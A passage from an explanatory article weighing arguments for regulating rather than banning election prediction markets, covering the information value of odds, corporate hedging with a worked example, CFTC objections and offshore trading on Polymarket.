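People who want to regulate the markets instead of banning them say the odds give the public useful information. That depends on how much the odds add to polls and free forecasts. In the 2026 midterms, they added little until the last part of the campaign. The odds also help on election night.

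Another argument is that businesses can use the contracts as insurance, which is called hedging. Suppose a solar company expects to lose $200,000 if a candidate who opposes its subsidies wins, and contracts on that candidate cost 40 cents. Before fees, buying 200,000 contracts for $80,000 fixes the company's loss at $80,000 whoever wins.

The CFTC objected in 2023 that an election result is only loosely connected to later policy. For example, a company that fears a candidate will cut its subsidies might buy 200,000 contracts that each pay $1 if the candidate wins. If the candidate wins but the subsidies survive, the company collects $200,000 without suffering the loss it feared. Few election markets are deep enough for a company to buy that many contracts near the quoted price. Typical political trades are also far too small to look like business insurance, though a few large hedgers could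 account for a lot of money. Nobody seems to have measured how much election trading is hedging.

Supporters of legal markets also warn that a ban would send bettors offshore. Polymarket's offshore exchange was the biggest venue in 2024, when Kalshi could offer election contracts only in the final month. But legal American exchanges have not ended offshore trading. Crane estimates that Americans still supplied about 30% of Polymarket's volume in the year to April 2026.

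A ban would probably reduce betting, since many people would not bother to disguise their location, but it might not keep odds out of the news. In 2024, newspapers and Elon Musk quoted odds from an offshore market that Americans were not supposed to use. If television channels did the same after a ban, viewers would still see election odds, and American regulators would have less power to find out who had moved them.
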